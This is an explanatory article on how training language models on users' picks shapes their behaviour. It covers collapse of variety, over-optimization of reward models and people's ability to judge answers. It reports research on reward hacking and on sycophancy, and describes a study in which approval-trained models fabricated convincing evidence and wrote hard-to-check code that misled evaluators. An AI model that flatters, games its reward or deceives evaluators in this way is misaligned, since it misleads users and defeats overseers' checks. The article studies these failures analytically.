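The variance measures how much the model's answers differ in appeal. Users' picks can change the model only if there are such differences, and each round reduces them. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward rises to the highest level the original model could reach while the variance falls to zero. The model then gives only the top-scoring answers, in the same proportions to each other as at the start. That leaves a good deal of variety if thousands of answers tie for the top score, but only one answer if there is a single best.

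When K is large, each round multiplies an answer's probability by exp(r), apart from scaling. After t rounds the factor is exp(t × r), which is exactly the RLHF optimum with β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining on picks therefore bring the tomato chatbot's share of confident answers to 87%, as RLHF does at β = 0.1. A developer running RLHF chooses β and can check the result, but someone who trains each new model on whatever people liked enough to post online doesn't choose β, and its effective value falls with every generation.

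#### A test with images

Ferbach and colleagues tried this with a model that generates small pictures in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, such as airplanes. In each round the model produced 50,000 pictures, a simulated chooser kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was an image classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the model collapsed to producing airplanes within ten rounds.

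In a second version of the experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever that answer was, so it didn't explicitly favour any subject. But the classifier's confidence was higher for some classes than others, and the proportions of the classes became increasingly unequal over the rounds. Users who pick answers for clarity could likewise end up selecting for the topics or opinions that are easiest to state clearly.

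The tomato chatbot's twelve rounds are not a forecast for any real product. No people took part, and the theory assumes that each new model copies the picked answers perfectly. A company would also have to train on nothing but picks twelve times.

#### Mixing in other data

Picked outputs usually make up only part of the training data. When Ferbach and colleagues repeated the confidence experiment with original pictures as two-thirds of each round's data, the classes stayed roughly equal. The average reward rose at first, then levelled off.

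The tomato chatbot behaves the same way. If a third of each round's data consists of picks and the rest comes from the original mix, the share of confident answers levels off at 11%. It levels off at 12% with half picks and at about 55% with 90% picks. With picks alone, it would reach 100%. The original data works like the KL penalty in RLHF, pulling the model back towards its starting point every round.

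The paper guarantees a limit on the model's drift only if picks make up less than 1/K of the data, where K is the number of candidates. That is less than half with two candidates and less than a quarter with four. The guarantee also assumes that the original data contains no earlier picks. This may not hold for text gathered from the web, which contains more AI-written material each year, some of it there because somebody liked it.

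### When the choosers disagree

The work so far assumes that all choosers share a single reward. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study two groups with different tastes, one making a share q of the picks and the other the rest. They prove that if the groups' favourite answers are far enough apart and there are many candidates, the model keeps producing both kinds, in shares close to q and 1 − q. They also show that this outcome matches a standard formula for a fair bargain, weighted by the groups' sizes.

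The number of candidates affects whether a style preferred by a minority survives. Suppose 60% of tomato owners always pick a confident answer if they can see one, and 40% always pick a plain one. With two candidates, the formula is the same as before, p + 0.2p(1 − p), and the plain style still disappears, because the people who prefer it increasingly see two confident answers and can't pick a plain one. With four candidates, they see a plain answer more often, and the share of confident answers levels off at about 68%. With a very large number, it levels off at 60%, the same as the share of owners who prefer confident answers. A two-answer screen is therefore the worst format for preserving a minority's preferred style, at least if the company retrains only on picks.

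In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Falahati and colleagues measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if every picture is of one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. A single preference reduced entropy to 0.03. Two preferences with equal influence kept it at 1.10, and five kept it at 1.69. But when one of two preferences had only 30% of the influence, entropy fell to 0.04, almost the same as with no minority. A lasting 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61. So disagreement among users can preserve variety, but in this test the pictures preferred by a fairly large minority still almost disappeared.

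The company also chooses, by filtering what its model learns before users see any of it. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) models this as two rounds of picking in each cycle, first by the owner and then by the public. If the two sides' favourite answers overlap, only the overlap survives in the long run. If they don't overlap, the owner's favourites survive, and the public only decides which of those become most common. The paper also proves that whenever the two sides differ, no scheme of this kind can at once keep both sides' distinctive favourites, give both equal influence, and reach a result that doesn't depend on where the model started. The proofs assume that picked outputs eventually swamp all other data and that tastes stay fixed, though people's preferences may change with exposure to the model.

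The Ferbach result that picking moves a model towards what its users like may not hold when models also train on each other's outputs. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that each train on a mixture of real data, their own outputs and the other's, with each model's users doing some of the picking. Using more picks for one model changes its outputs, which changes the other model, whose outputs then enter the first model's training data. Under some conditions, this feedback means that more picking leaves the first model further from its own users' preferences. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) shows that malicious users who pick against genuine users' tastes can also keep a model from settling on what genuine users like, even when its developer mixes in real data.

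### What else was on the screen

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores, so it treats a choice between two excellent answers the same way as a choice between two terrible ones. If a user picks one of two wrong diagnoses, that diagnosis therefore counts as a success, and DPO directly makes it more likely relative to the other.

Lambert notes that models can learn from well-labelled comparisons even when every answer is wrong, since a less wrong answer still shows which direction is better. Developers of two recent open models relied on a similar idea. They took all their chosen answers from a large model and all their rejected ones from a tiny model, on the theory that the difference between the answers matters more than the quality of either. This works if the answers differ in quality. When two answers share the same error, they differ mostly in style, so the model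 will learn style from the pick.

With three or more candidates, the other answers on the screen can also distort the scores. The K-way formula assumes that adding a third option never changes the ratio between the chances of the first two (the independence of irrelevant alternatives). *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how this assumption fails, using guesses at someone's favourite pet as the answers. Suppose people are evenly split between "dog" and "cat", and then "feline" is added. Cat lovers now divide their picks between "cat" and "feline", while dog lovers all still pick "dog". The formula therefore scores "dog" above "cat", even though the two animals are equally popular.

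The same thing can happen to the tomato chatbot. Suppose again that 60% of users always want a confident answer, 40% always want a plain one, and all users choose at random between answers of the same style. What the reward model learns then depends on which answers were shown together.

| Answers on the screen | Share of picks for each | Fitted gap in favour of confidence | Confident answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 |
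|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confident, one plain | 60%; 40% | 0.41 | 14% | 87% |
| One confident, two plain | 60%; 20% and 20% | 1.10 | 25% | over 99.9% |
| Two confident, one plain | 30% and 30%; 40% | −0.29 | 8% | 0.6% |

All three rows have the same users with the same tastes. In the last row, the two confident answers split their supporters, so the plain answer comes first with 40% and training eliminates the style that most users prefer. Breaking the three-way picks into pairs doesn't fix this, because the plain answer still beats each confident one by 40 picks to 30.

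The distortion works against whichever kind of answer appears most often, so it can push a model away from what the majority likes even after the model has learned it. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, 60% of people preferred one kind of message, and the original model already produced that kind 80% of the time. Standard RLHF and DPO both moved the model further towards the popular kind when each comparison had two messages, but almost entirely to the unpopular kind when comparisons had more.

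The same reversal appeared in a reward model trained on real text. The question was whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and the answers came from GPT-3.5, which was brief, and GPT-4, which added some background. GPT-4 also stood in for the human choosers, and it picked its own, longer answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs correctly predicted around 70% of picks in new comparisons. The researchers then trained another on sets of four, with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The longer answers still won 70% of the time, but they split those wins three ways, so each won only about 23% of the time, against 30% for the single short one. The second reward model gave the short answers higher scores, and its predictions were worse than guessing.

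The experiment used a single question and no human choosers, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in any product. ChatGPT's two-answer screen avoids this problem. Midjourney's grid of four images and Codex's sets of several solutions could have it, especially when some of the options are nearly identical, unless their makers correct for it.

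## When does selecting harder make answers worse?

Selecting harder means keeping only the very highest-scoring answers. This improves answers as long as those with higher scores are also better. It makes them worse when the traits that earn extra points also lower quality, or when most of the top-scoring answers are bad. This is called over-optimization, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update may be an example.

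### Measuring how hard a system selects

In best-of-N sampling, N alone sets how hard the system selects. Researchers convert N into a KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers.

To see where the conversion comes from, rank every answer the model might give by its score, and let u be the share of answers that score lower than a particular one. That answer wins if all N − 1 rivals score lower, which happens with probability u^(N−1). It could be any of the N candidates, so best-of-N makes it N × u^(N−1) times as common as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. Among those answers ln u averages −1/N, which gives

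KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

That is 0.19 nats for two candidates, 0.64 for four and 5.9 for a thousand. Once N is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

Many papers treated this formula as exact until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that it is only an upper bound. It overstates the distance when a model often gives the same answer. Suppose a model can give only two answers, each half the time. The best of four is then the better answer 15 times out of 16, and the true KL is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. The true KL can't exceed 0.69 for any N, because selection can at most return the better answer every time. For answers several paragraphs long, which almost never come out the same twice, the formula is close to exact if N isn't too large.

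A user picking between two answers therefore selects weakly, moving the answer by at most 0.19 nats. Training can move it much further. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning at β = 0.1 raised the tomato chatbot's share of confident answers from 10% to 87%. That is a move of 1.6 nats, about the same as keeping the best of 13 answers to every request. Millions of picks give the developer a score that seems precise enough to optimize this hard, though collecting them doesn't by itself move the model this far.

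### Quality plus appeal

Suppose the score that decides a pick is an answer's quality plus its appeal. For the tomato owner, quality is how much the advice would help the plant, and appeal is everything else that makes people like an answer, such as confidence or a friendly tone. Across the model's possible answers, both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Quality has a variance of 1 and appeal a variance of 3, so answers differ more in appeal than in quality.

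If quality and appeal are independent, the score has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The highest of four draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.03, so the highest-scoring of four answers is on average 2.06 above the mean. Quality accounts for a quarter of the score's variance, so it gets a quarter of the gain, or 0.51. The other 1.54 goes to appeal, but the gardener still gets better advice than without selection.

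Appealing answers might tend to be worse, for example because a good answer to a hard question has to admit doubt. If the correlation between quality and appeal is −0.7, the score's variance falls to about 1.58. The highest-scoring of four answers is then expected to be 1.47 higher in appeal and 0.17 lower in quality than the average answer.

The general formula shows when this happens:

average change in quality = m × (σq² + ρ × σq × σa) / σs

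Here m is the average highest value in N standard normal draws, ρ is the correlation, and σq, σa and σs are the standard deviations of quality, appeal and the score. Since m and σs are positive, quality falls whenever the part in brackets is negative, which means

ρ < −σq/σa

In the example, the threshold is −1/1.73, or −0.58.

| Candidates | KL in nats | Change in quality, no correlation | Change in quality, correlation −0.7 |
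|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | +0.28 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0.64 | +0.51 | −0.17 |
| 16 | 1.84 | +0.88 | −0.30 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | +1.62 | −0.55 |

If quality varies more than appeal, the threshold is below −1. No correlation can be that low, so selection always helps. But the example also assumes that users fully notice quality. If quality counts only a tenth as much towards their picks, selection makes answers worse at any correlation below −0.06. If users can't judge quality at all, any negative correlation is enough to make answers worse.

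A similar test works without assuming bell curves. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that best-of-N changes the average level of any trait by exactly N times the covariance between that trait and u^(N−1), where u is again the answer's rank by score. A trait, wanted or not, becomes more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring answers.

One experiment used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Increasing N, the number of replies the reward model chooses from, made agreement with the wrong answer more common on those questions and less common on the others.

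### Better, then worse

In the bell-curve example, quality either keeps rising or keeps falling as N grows. In the experiment that started this line of research, it rose and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how true quality changes as a developer selects harder by an imperfect score. This would have required an enormous number of human judgements, so they used a model to judge the answers instead.

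This "gold" judge was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and the experiment treated its scores as true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those pairs. They then selected harder and harder by a smaller model's score, called the proxy score, and checked the results with the gold judge. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

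Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two curves fitted the change in the gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The values of a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast answers improve early on, and b describes how much the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

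Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to improve answers, and also to make them worse. Comparing the two methods by KL divergence in nats is therefore misleading, including for the tomato chatbot's "best of 13". The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead.

Larger reward models and more data both improved results and reduced over-optimization, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't. Using a larger language model to write the answers made little difference to where quality peaked. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from selection, but over-optimized by about the same amount.

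Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy, as quality does in the first tomato example. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher may work well for ordinary answers but not for much longer ones. The researchers had seen trained models produce very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

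The main limitation is that the gold judge was a model. The experiment measures what happens when a reward model copies its judge imperfectly, but not when the judge's scores don't match what people need. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this second source of error, citing a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to only look as if it was grasping a ball. Both kinds of error can occur with users' picks.

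### How hard a given number of picks allows

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. For M comparisons and a limit of K nats on how far the model may move, they prove that in a simplified setting

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. They also show that a suitable method can come within a constant factor of this limit.

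The limit has two parts because both the model's distance from the original and the information from comparisons can restrict improvement. A model that stays close to the original can't give only exceptional answers. Choosing the best of four answers moves the model 0.64 nats from the original and raises the score by 1.03 standard deviations, while the formula allows at most 1.13 at that distance. M comparisons also involve at most 2M different answers, so a developer can't use them to identify an answer better than the best of those.

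K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of picks. Ten times as many picks justify moving the model about 2.3 nats further. Moving it less forgoes some of the improvement the picks could support, and moving it more risks over-optimization. Returns also diminish quickly. If gains grow with √(ln M), going from a million picks to a billion raises the maximum gain by only about 22%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and best-of-N up to 8,192. For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 99.0% for a curve based on ln M and only 57% for a straight line in M. The first two are too close for this test to really separate them, but the results for two larger reward models favoured √(ln M). The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that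 changed about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

The 1,000 training requests were real users' requests from LMArena's public release, but a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied all of the preferences. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

### When wrong answers take the top scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) gives another reason why answers can improve and then get worse. It studies problems with definite answers, such as maths questions, where best-of-N succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer scores higher than every wrong one.

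If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ × √(2 ln n). When n is small, the mean matters most, so correct answers win if they score higher on average. As n grows, the second term takes over, and the group with more widely spread scores eventually wins. If correct answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up at about

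n = exp((μc − μw)² / (2 × (σw − σc)²))

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. A reward model can thus be right about most pairs of answers and still choose a wrong one almost every time from a large enough set.

The turning point depends very strongly on the difference in spread. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average. Wrong answers catch up at about 7 candidates if their standard deviation is 0.5 larger, about 260 if it is 0.3 larger, and about 270,000 if it is 0.2 larger. These figures are rough, especially the 7, because the approximation works best with many candidates.

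Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score real answers, 10,000 for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score than wrong ones but a narrower spread. Overall accuracy still rose with N, from 32.6% at 32 candidates to 37.3% at 8,192 with one of the smaller reward models, presumably because many of the turning points lay at still larger N. In the cases that the researchers class as reward hacking, accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over the same range.

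A user choosing between two answers selects far too weakly to make answers worse, but a developer could reach that point by using a reward model trained on users' picks to choose among thousands of candidates. The study covers only problems with checkable answers, and none of its experiments used picks from a live product.

### Stopping in time

As a precaution, developers can select less hard by using fewer candidates, increasing the penalty for diverging from the original model (the KL penalty), or stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It changed how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training set-up.

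*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes early stopping in a large reasoning model meant for real use. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, but the developers used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 because they found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The preferences came from another language model, so this is evidence about how long developers trust a reward model, rather than about users' picks in particular.

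Knowing when to stop is hard because the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has peaked. Yano and colleagues tried to estimate the turning point from the scores alone. Their method fits two bell curves to the scores and assumes that the higher-scoring curve contains the correct answers. It stops if the lower-scoring curve is wider and the estimated turning point has passed. With the small reward model described above, the method raised accuracy in the reward-hacking cases from 3.7% to 7.9% at the largest budget. Overall accuracy stayed the same, and the main benefit was generating 28% fewer answers.

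Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes, so that the reward model is trained on the kind of answers it now scores. Cursor does something similar with programmers' reactions through its frequent releases. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test. In their formula, fresh feedback offsets some of the late decline but leaves a unchanged, so it does not reduce the effect of ordinary noise in the reward model.

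### What more clicks can and can't fix

More picks reduce random error. If users choose the confident tomato answer 60% of the time, the standard error of that estimate is about 5 percentage points with 100 picks and about 0.05 with a million.

More picks can't remove an error that most users share. Suppose the plain answer is better in most pairs because it warns the gardener that overwatering may not be the cause, but 60% of picks go to the confident answer. Collecting more picks would then make the developer surer of the wrong result.

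Learning from more picks can make the selected answers worse. We can add the reward model's own random error to the earlier score as a third part, with a variance of 4 when there are few picks to learn from. If quality and appeal are independent, removing this error raises the quality gain for the best of four from 0.36 to 0.51. If their correlation is −0.7, removing it increases the quality loss from 0.09 to 0.17, because the reward model then predicts users' picks more accurately and those picks favour worse answers.

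Shapira and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agreement with false beliefs. They assume unlimited comparisons, which remove sampling noise, and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. The learned reward still favours agreement if choosers favour it on average, measured in log-odds over pairs where one answer agrees with the false belief and the other corrects it.

The best large-scale evidence on the effect of more votes comes from public forums. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, using readers' votes as preferences. With more data, the models steadily improved at spotting answers with planted errors and well-written answers that missed the point. Larger models also got better at recognizing correct answers in subjects such as maths and coding. This suggests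 that public votes can teach a reward model something about correctness. But Stack Exchange voters may know the subject or have tried the solution, which usually isn't true of a chatbot user seeing two answers for the first time.

On tests of subjective preference, which included real users' votes from LMArena, more data brought no clear improvement. Wang and colleagues think style is part of the reason. Their larger models were more neutral about style, while some of the tests favoured longer or richer answers. If so, a reward model can get better at judging answers but not at predicting which ones chatbot users will pick.

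Some of the problem comes from reward models rather than users. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's on pairs of answers designed to isolate superficial features. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models tended to reward features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. Better data could in principle correct this kind of error, because people's choices don't favour these features.

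To correct for a preference that users do share, a developer has to decide that their picks are wrong and adjust the reward, for example by subtracting points for length. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several related cues at once, so correcting for one shifts the optimisation pressure to the others. A chatbot penalised for long answers may start giving more flattering ones to win users' picks.

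## Do people pick the correct answer?

More picks make a developer surer of which answers users favour, so it matters whether those answers are correct. Users usually favour correct answers when the errors in the others are easy to see. They do much worse when finding an error takes careful reading, a calculation or a search, and confident wording makes errors even harder to notice.

### How often users and experts agree

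*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed 128,317 votes cast on Arena in mid-2024 and mid-2025. A language model scored every answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much voters cared about accuracy compared with length, layout, tone and other traits. Accuracy mattered most, though how much it mattered depended on the request and differed widely between users.

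The method favours that result because it assumes that a less accurate answer is never better, other things being equal, so it couldn't have found that voters prefer errors. The language model that scored accuracy may also miss some of the same errors as voters. Accuracy doesn't outweigh everything else. In a simulation, Fradkin and colleagues served each user the answer that best fitted the request and the user's tastes. These answers beat those of the best single model 65% of the time, although they came from models with lower average benchmark scores (63 against 70).

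Other researchers have compared votes with expert judgements. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, graduate students re-judged a sample of votes, checking facts with a search engine for three to five minutes per comparison. They agreed with the voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. The paper attributes most of the difference to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. The voters still ranked the models correctly, preferring GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 in 81% of their votes, compared with 87–89% of the experts'.

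Later sites produced similar figures. On *VisionArena* (2024), where people ask about images, users agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time, excluding ties. On *Search Arena* (2025), which compares chatbots that search the web, users and experts agreed 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Its researchers explicitly do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. For *SciArena* (2025), a site for questions about scientific literature, the researchers re-examined 133 votes and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

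Surge AI reports a far worse result: it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has almost twice the area. But the company has a rival leaderboard graded by experts, and it didn't publish its method. Its figure may also depend on how it counted ties. With ties included, VisionArena's experts disagreed with users 44% of the time, but they disagreed with each other 41% of the time.

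Voters rarely miss obvious failures. *RSI Arena* (2026), a comparison site that ran at a language-model conference and online, sometimes included an off-topic answer as a check, and voters passed 261 of these 269 checks. But anyone who has read the question can reject an off-topic answer, so the checks don't show whether voters can spot an answer that is on topic but wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis of a tomato plant.

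### Evaluators who were trying to find errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model for approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. They used two small models that are now old, one for each task.

In the first task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens, then wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

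In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on their own test cases. They earned $9 for a fully confident correct verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one, with smaller differences for less certain verdicts.

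The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One used a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Arena, so users' picks supplied the training signal, and the other used one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each puzzle, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. They then showed evaluators answers from before and after training, without saying which was which.

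| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The false-positive rate in the last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. In the second row, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

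The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model's work. Those judging passages used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71–90% of evaluators, depending on the row of the table, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

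The evaluators' written reasons help explain what went wrong. Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and it could start out defending one answer and end up defending the other. The trained version stuck to its choice and made up more convincing evidence for it. When it invented figures about the economics of open-access journals, an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

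The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, which was hard to check by reading. It also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one pair of programs, the untrained model's passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed only 33%. Evaluators noticed a missing condition in the untrained model's program because its structure was clear, but the trained model's program passed all three tests they wrote for it.

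Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding only correct answers or programs that passed every test, then had people judge the results on 160 of the same questions. Correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The question-answering model was not rewarded for arguing well, and its unconvincing explanations left evaluators unsure. The false-positive rate increased much less than in the main runs. A company choosing between these models by approval would probably have released the less accurate one.

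### What happened when others repeated it

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) had planned to build on the experiment but found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training, the software cut each passage to roughly 480 tokens before the model received it. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the resulting examples as lacking the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can learn to give answers that sound right, but it can hardly learn to answer correctly.

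The researchers repeated the version based on Arena votes, using Llama 3.1, a newer model that reasoned before answering. This time they gave the passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues think this may have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they didn't rerun that task or repeat the human evaluations.

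*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes the original team's reply. The team argues that popular training software often truncates text, and that a reward model that isn't given the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

The second argument has some force for chatbot users, since the gardener has no reference text to check a diagnosis against. The first has little force, because a chatbot normally receives the whole question. Neither team tested the combination closest to an ordinary chat, in which the model has the information it needs but the judge doesn't. So the experiment is weak evidence that normal training on picks makes a model more misleading. It is better evidence that people approve wrong answers, since evaluators with the passage in front of them and money at stake still approved 70% of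 the wrong answers from a model trained to win approval.

### Confident wording

Invented statistics make an answer sound authoritative, but tone can hide errors even without them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and hid those instructions from the paid raters. One group of raters scored overall quality, another marked errors and a third scored how assertive each answer was. To estimate the true error rate, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

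Raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, missing more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought errors were more common in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers had found the opposite. The researchers knew what they were looking for, so their labels aren't fully independent, but the raters' mistakes varied with tone as the researchers had predicted.

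Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), perhaps partly because good answers sound more assured. But in a separate test, a factual error lowered the overall score much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters also marked answers as less factual when the researchers had paired them with the wrong question, even though the pairing can't change whether a statement is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer and then judge its details to match.

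In every language tested in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied too heavily on answers worded with strong certainty. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) used formality, length and the number of citations as cues to quality, and these cues could mask factual errors. The evaluators also described checking answers as overwhelming.

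Suppose users ask about tomatoes and see two answers, one right and one a wrong guess. They notice the mistake 70% of the time if the guess is worded plainly and 50% of the time if it is worded confidently, and when they miss it they choose at random. They then pick the wrong answer 15% of the time if it is plain and 25% of the time if it is confident. Users choose correctly at least 75% of the time, but their picks still reward a model for sounding sure when it has to guess.

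### From raters to users

Users have some advantages over paid raters. A gardener asking about a plant, for example, knows whether it is in a pot or a bed and what kind of help would be useful, while a rater can only guess. The gardener will also have to live with the result.

People often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer, and they may barely read its reply. RSI Arena counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. In the site's second round, 125 of 1,444 votes (about 9%) failed its checks, even though the voters had come to the site to compare models. Users who are interrupted during a task to pick an answer have less reason to be careful.

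People can also hold their preferences very weakly. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), people compared unfamiliar texts, and Wu then secretly swapped some of their recorded preferences. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. People might well remember a choice about their own question better than one about a stranger's text. Wu also found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels used to train reward models halved the reward signal but hardly changed the models' accuracy on standard pairwise tests. A developer relying on those tests could therefore miss the damage.

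Users also decide whether to respond at all. Liu and colleagues found that positive feedback was rare in real chat logs and slightly more likely to follow toxic requests. In the examples they read, some users praised a model for complying with requests it should have refused, partly to encourage it to go further. *WildReward* (2026), a project that trains reward models on chat logs, reports that users also often react badly when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. This problem may be small in ordinary logs, since Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were no more common among responses that drew complaints.

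They also trained two older models towards answers that users had praised and away from those they had criticized. With feedback from Arena's logs, one model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a benchmark of difficult requests and didn't change on an easier benchmark. The other model improved on the easier benchmark and barely changed on the harder one. Feedback from the logs of WildChat, a free chatbot that people used for everyday tasks, gave better results, especially for the second model. So users' reactions carry some information about quality, but how much seems to depend on who is reacting and why.

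Most direct comparisons between users and experts come from the arena sites. According to the Chatbot Arena paper, that site's voters are probably mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy testing models. They may be better at spotting errors than the average ChatGPT user, or just more interested in trick questions. Models have also improved since the 2024 comparison, which used systems whose errors were often easy to find. The errors that remain are probably harder to spot.

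### When the error comes to light

Users judge best when they can test an answer on the spot. A programmer can run a script, and someone with a spreadsheet can check whether a formula gives the right total. But the test has to be good enough to catch errors. Wen's evaluators could run every program and still approved nearly half of the wrong ones after the model's training. Users also have to test the answers before they pick, and they have little reason to run both if they are asked for a preference as soon as the two appear. The voter who accepted the claim about the cake pans could have disproved it with a minute of arithmetic.

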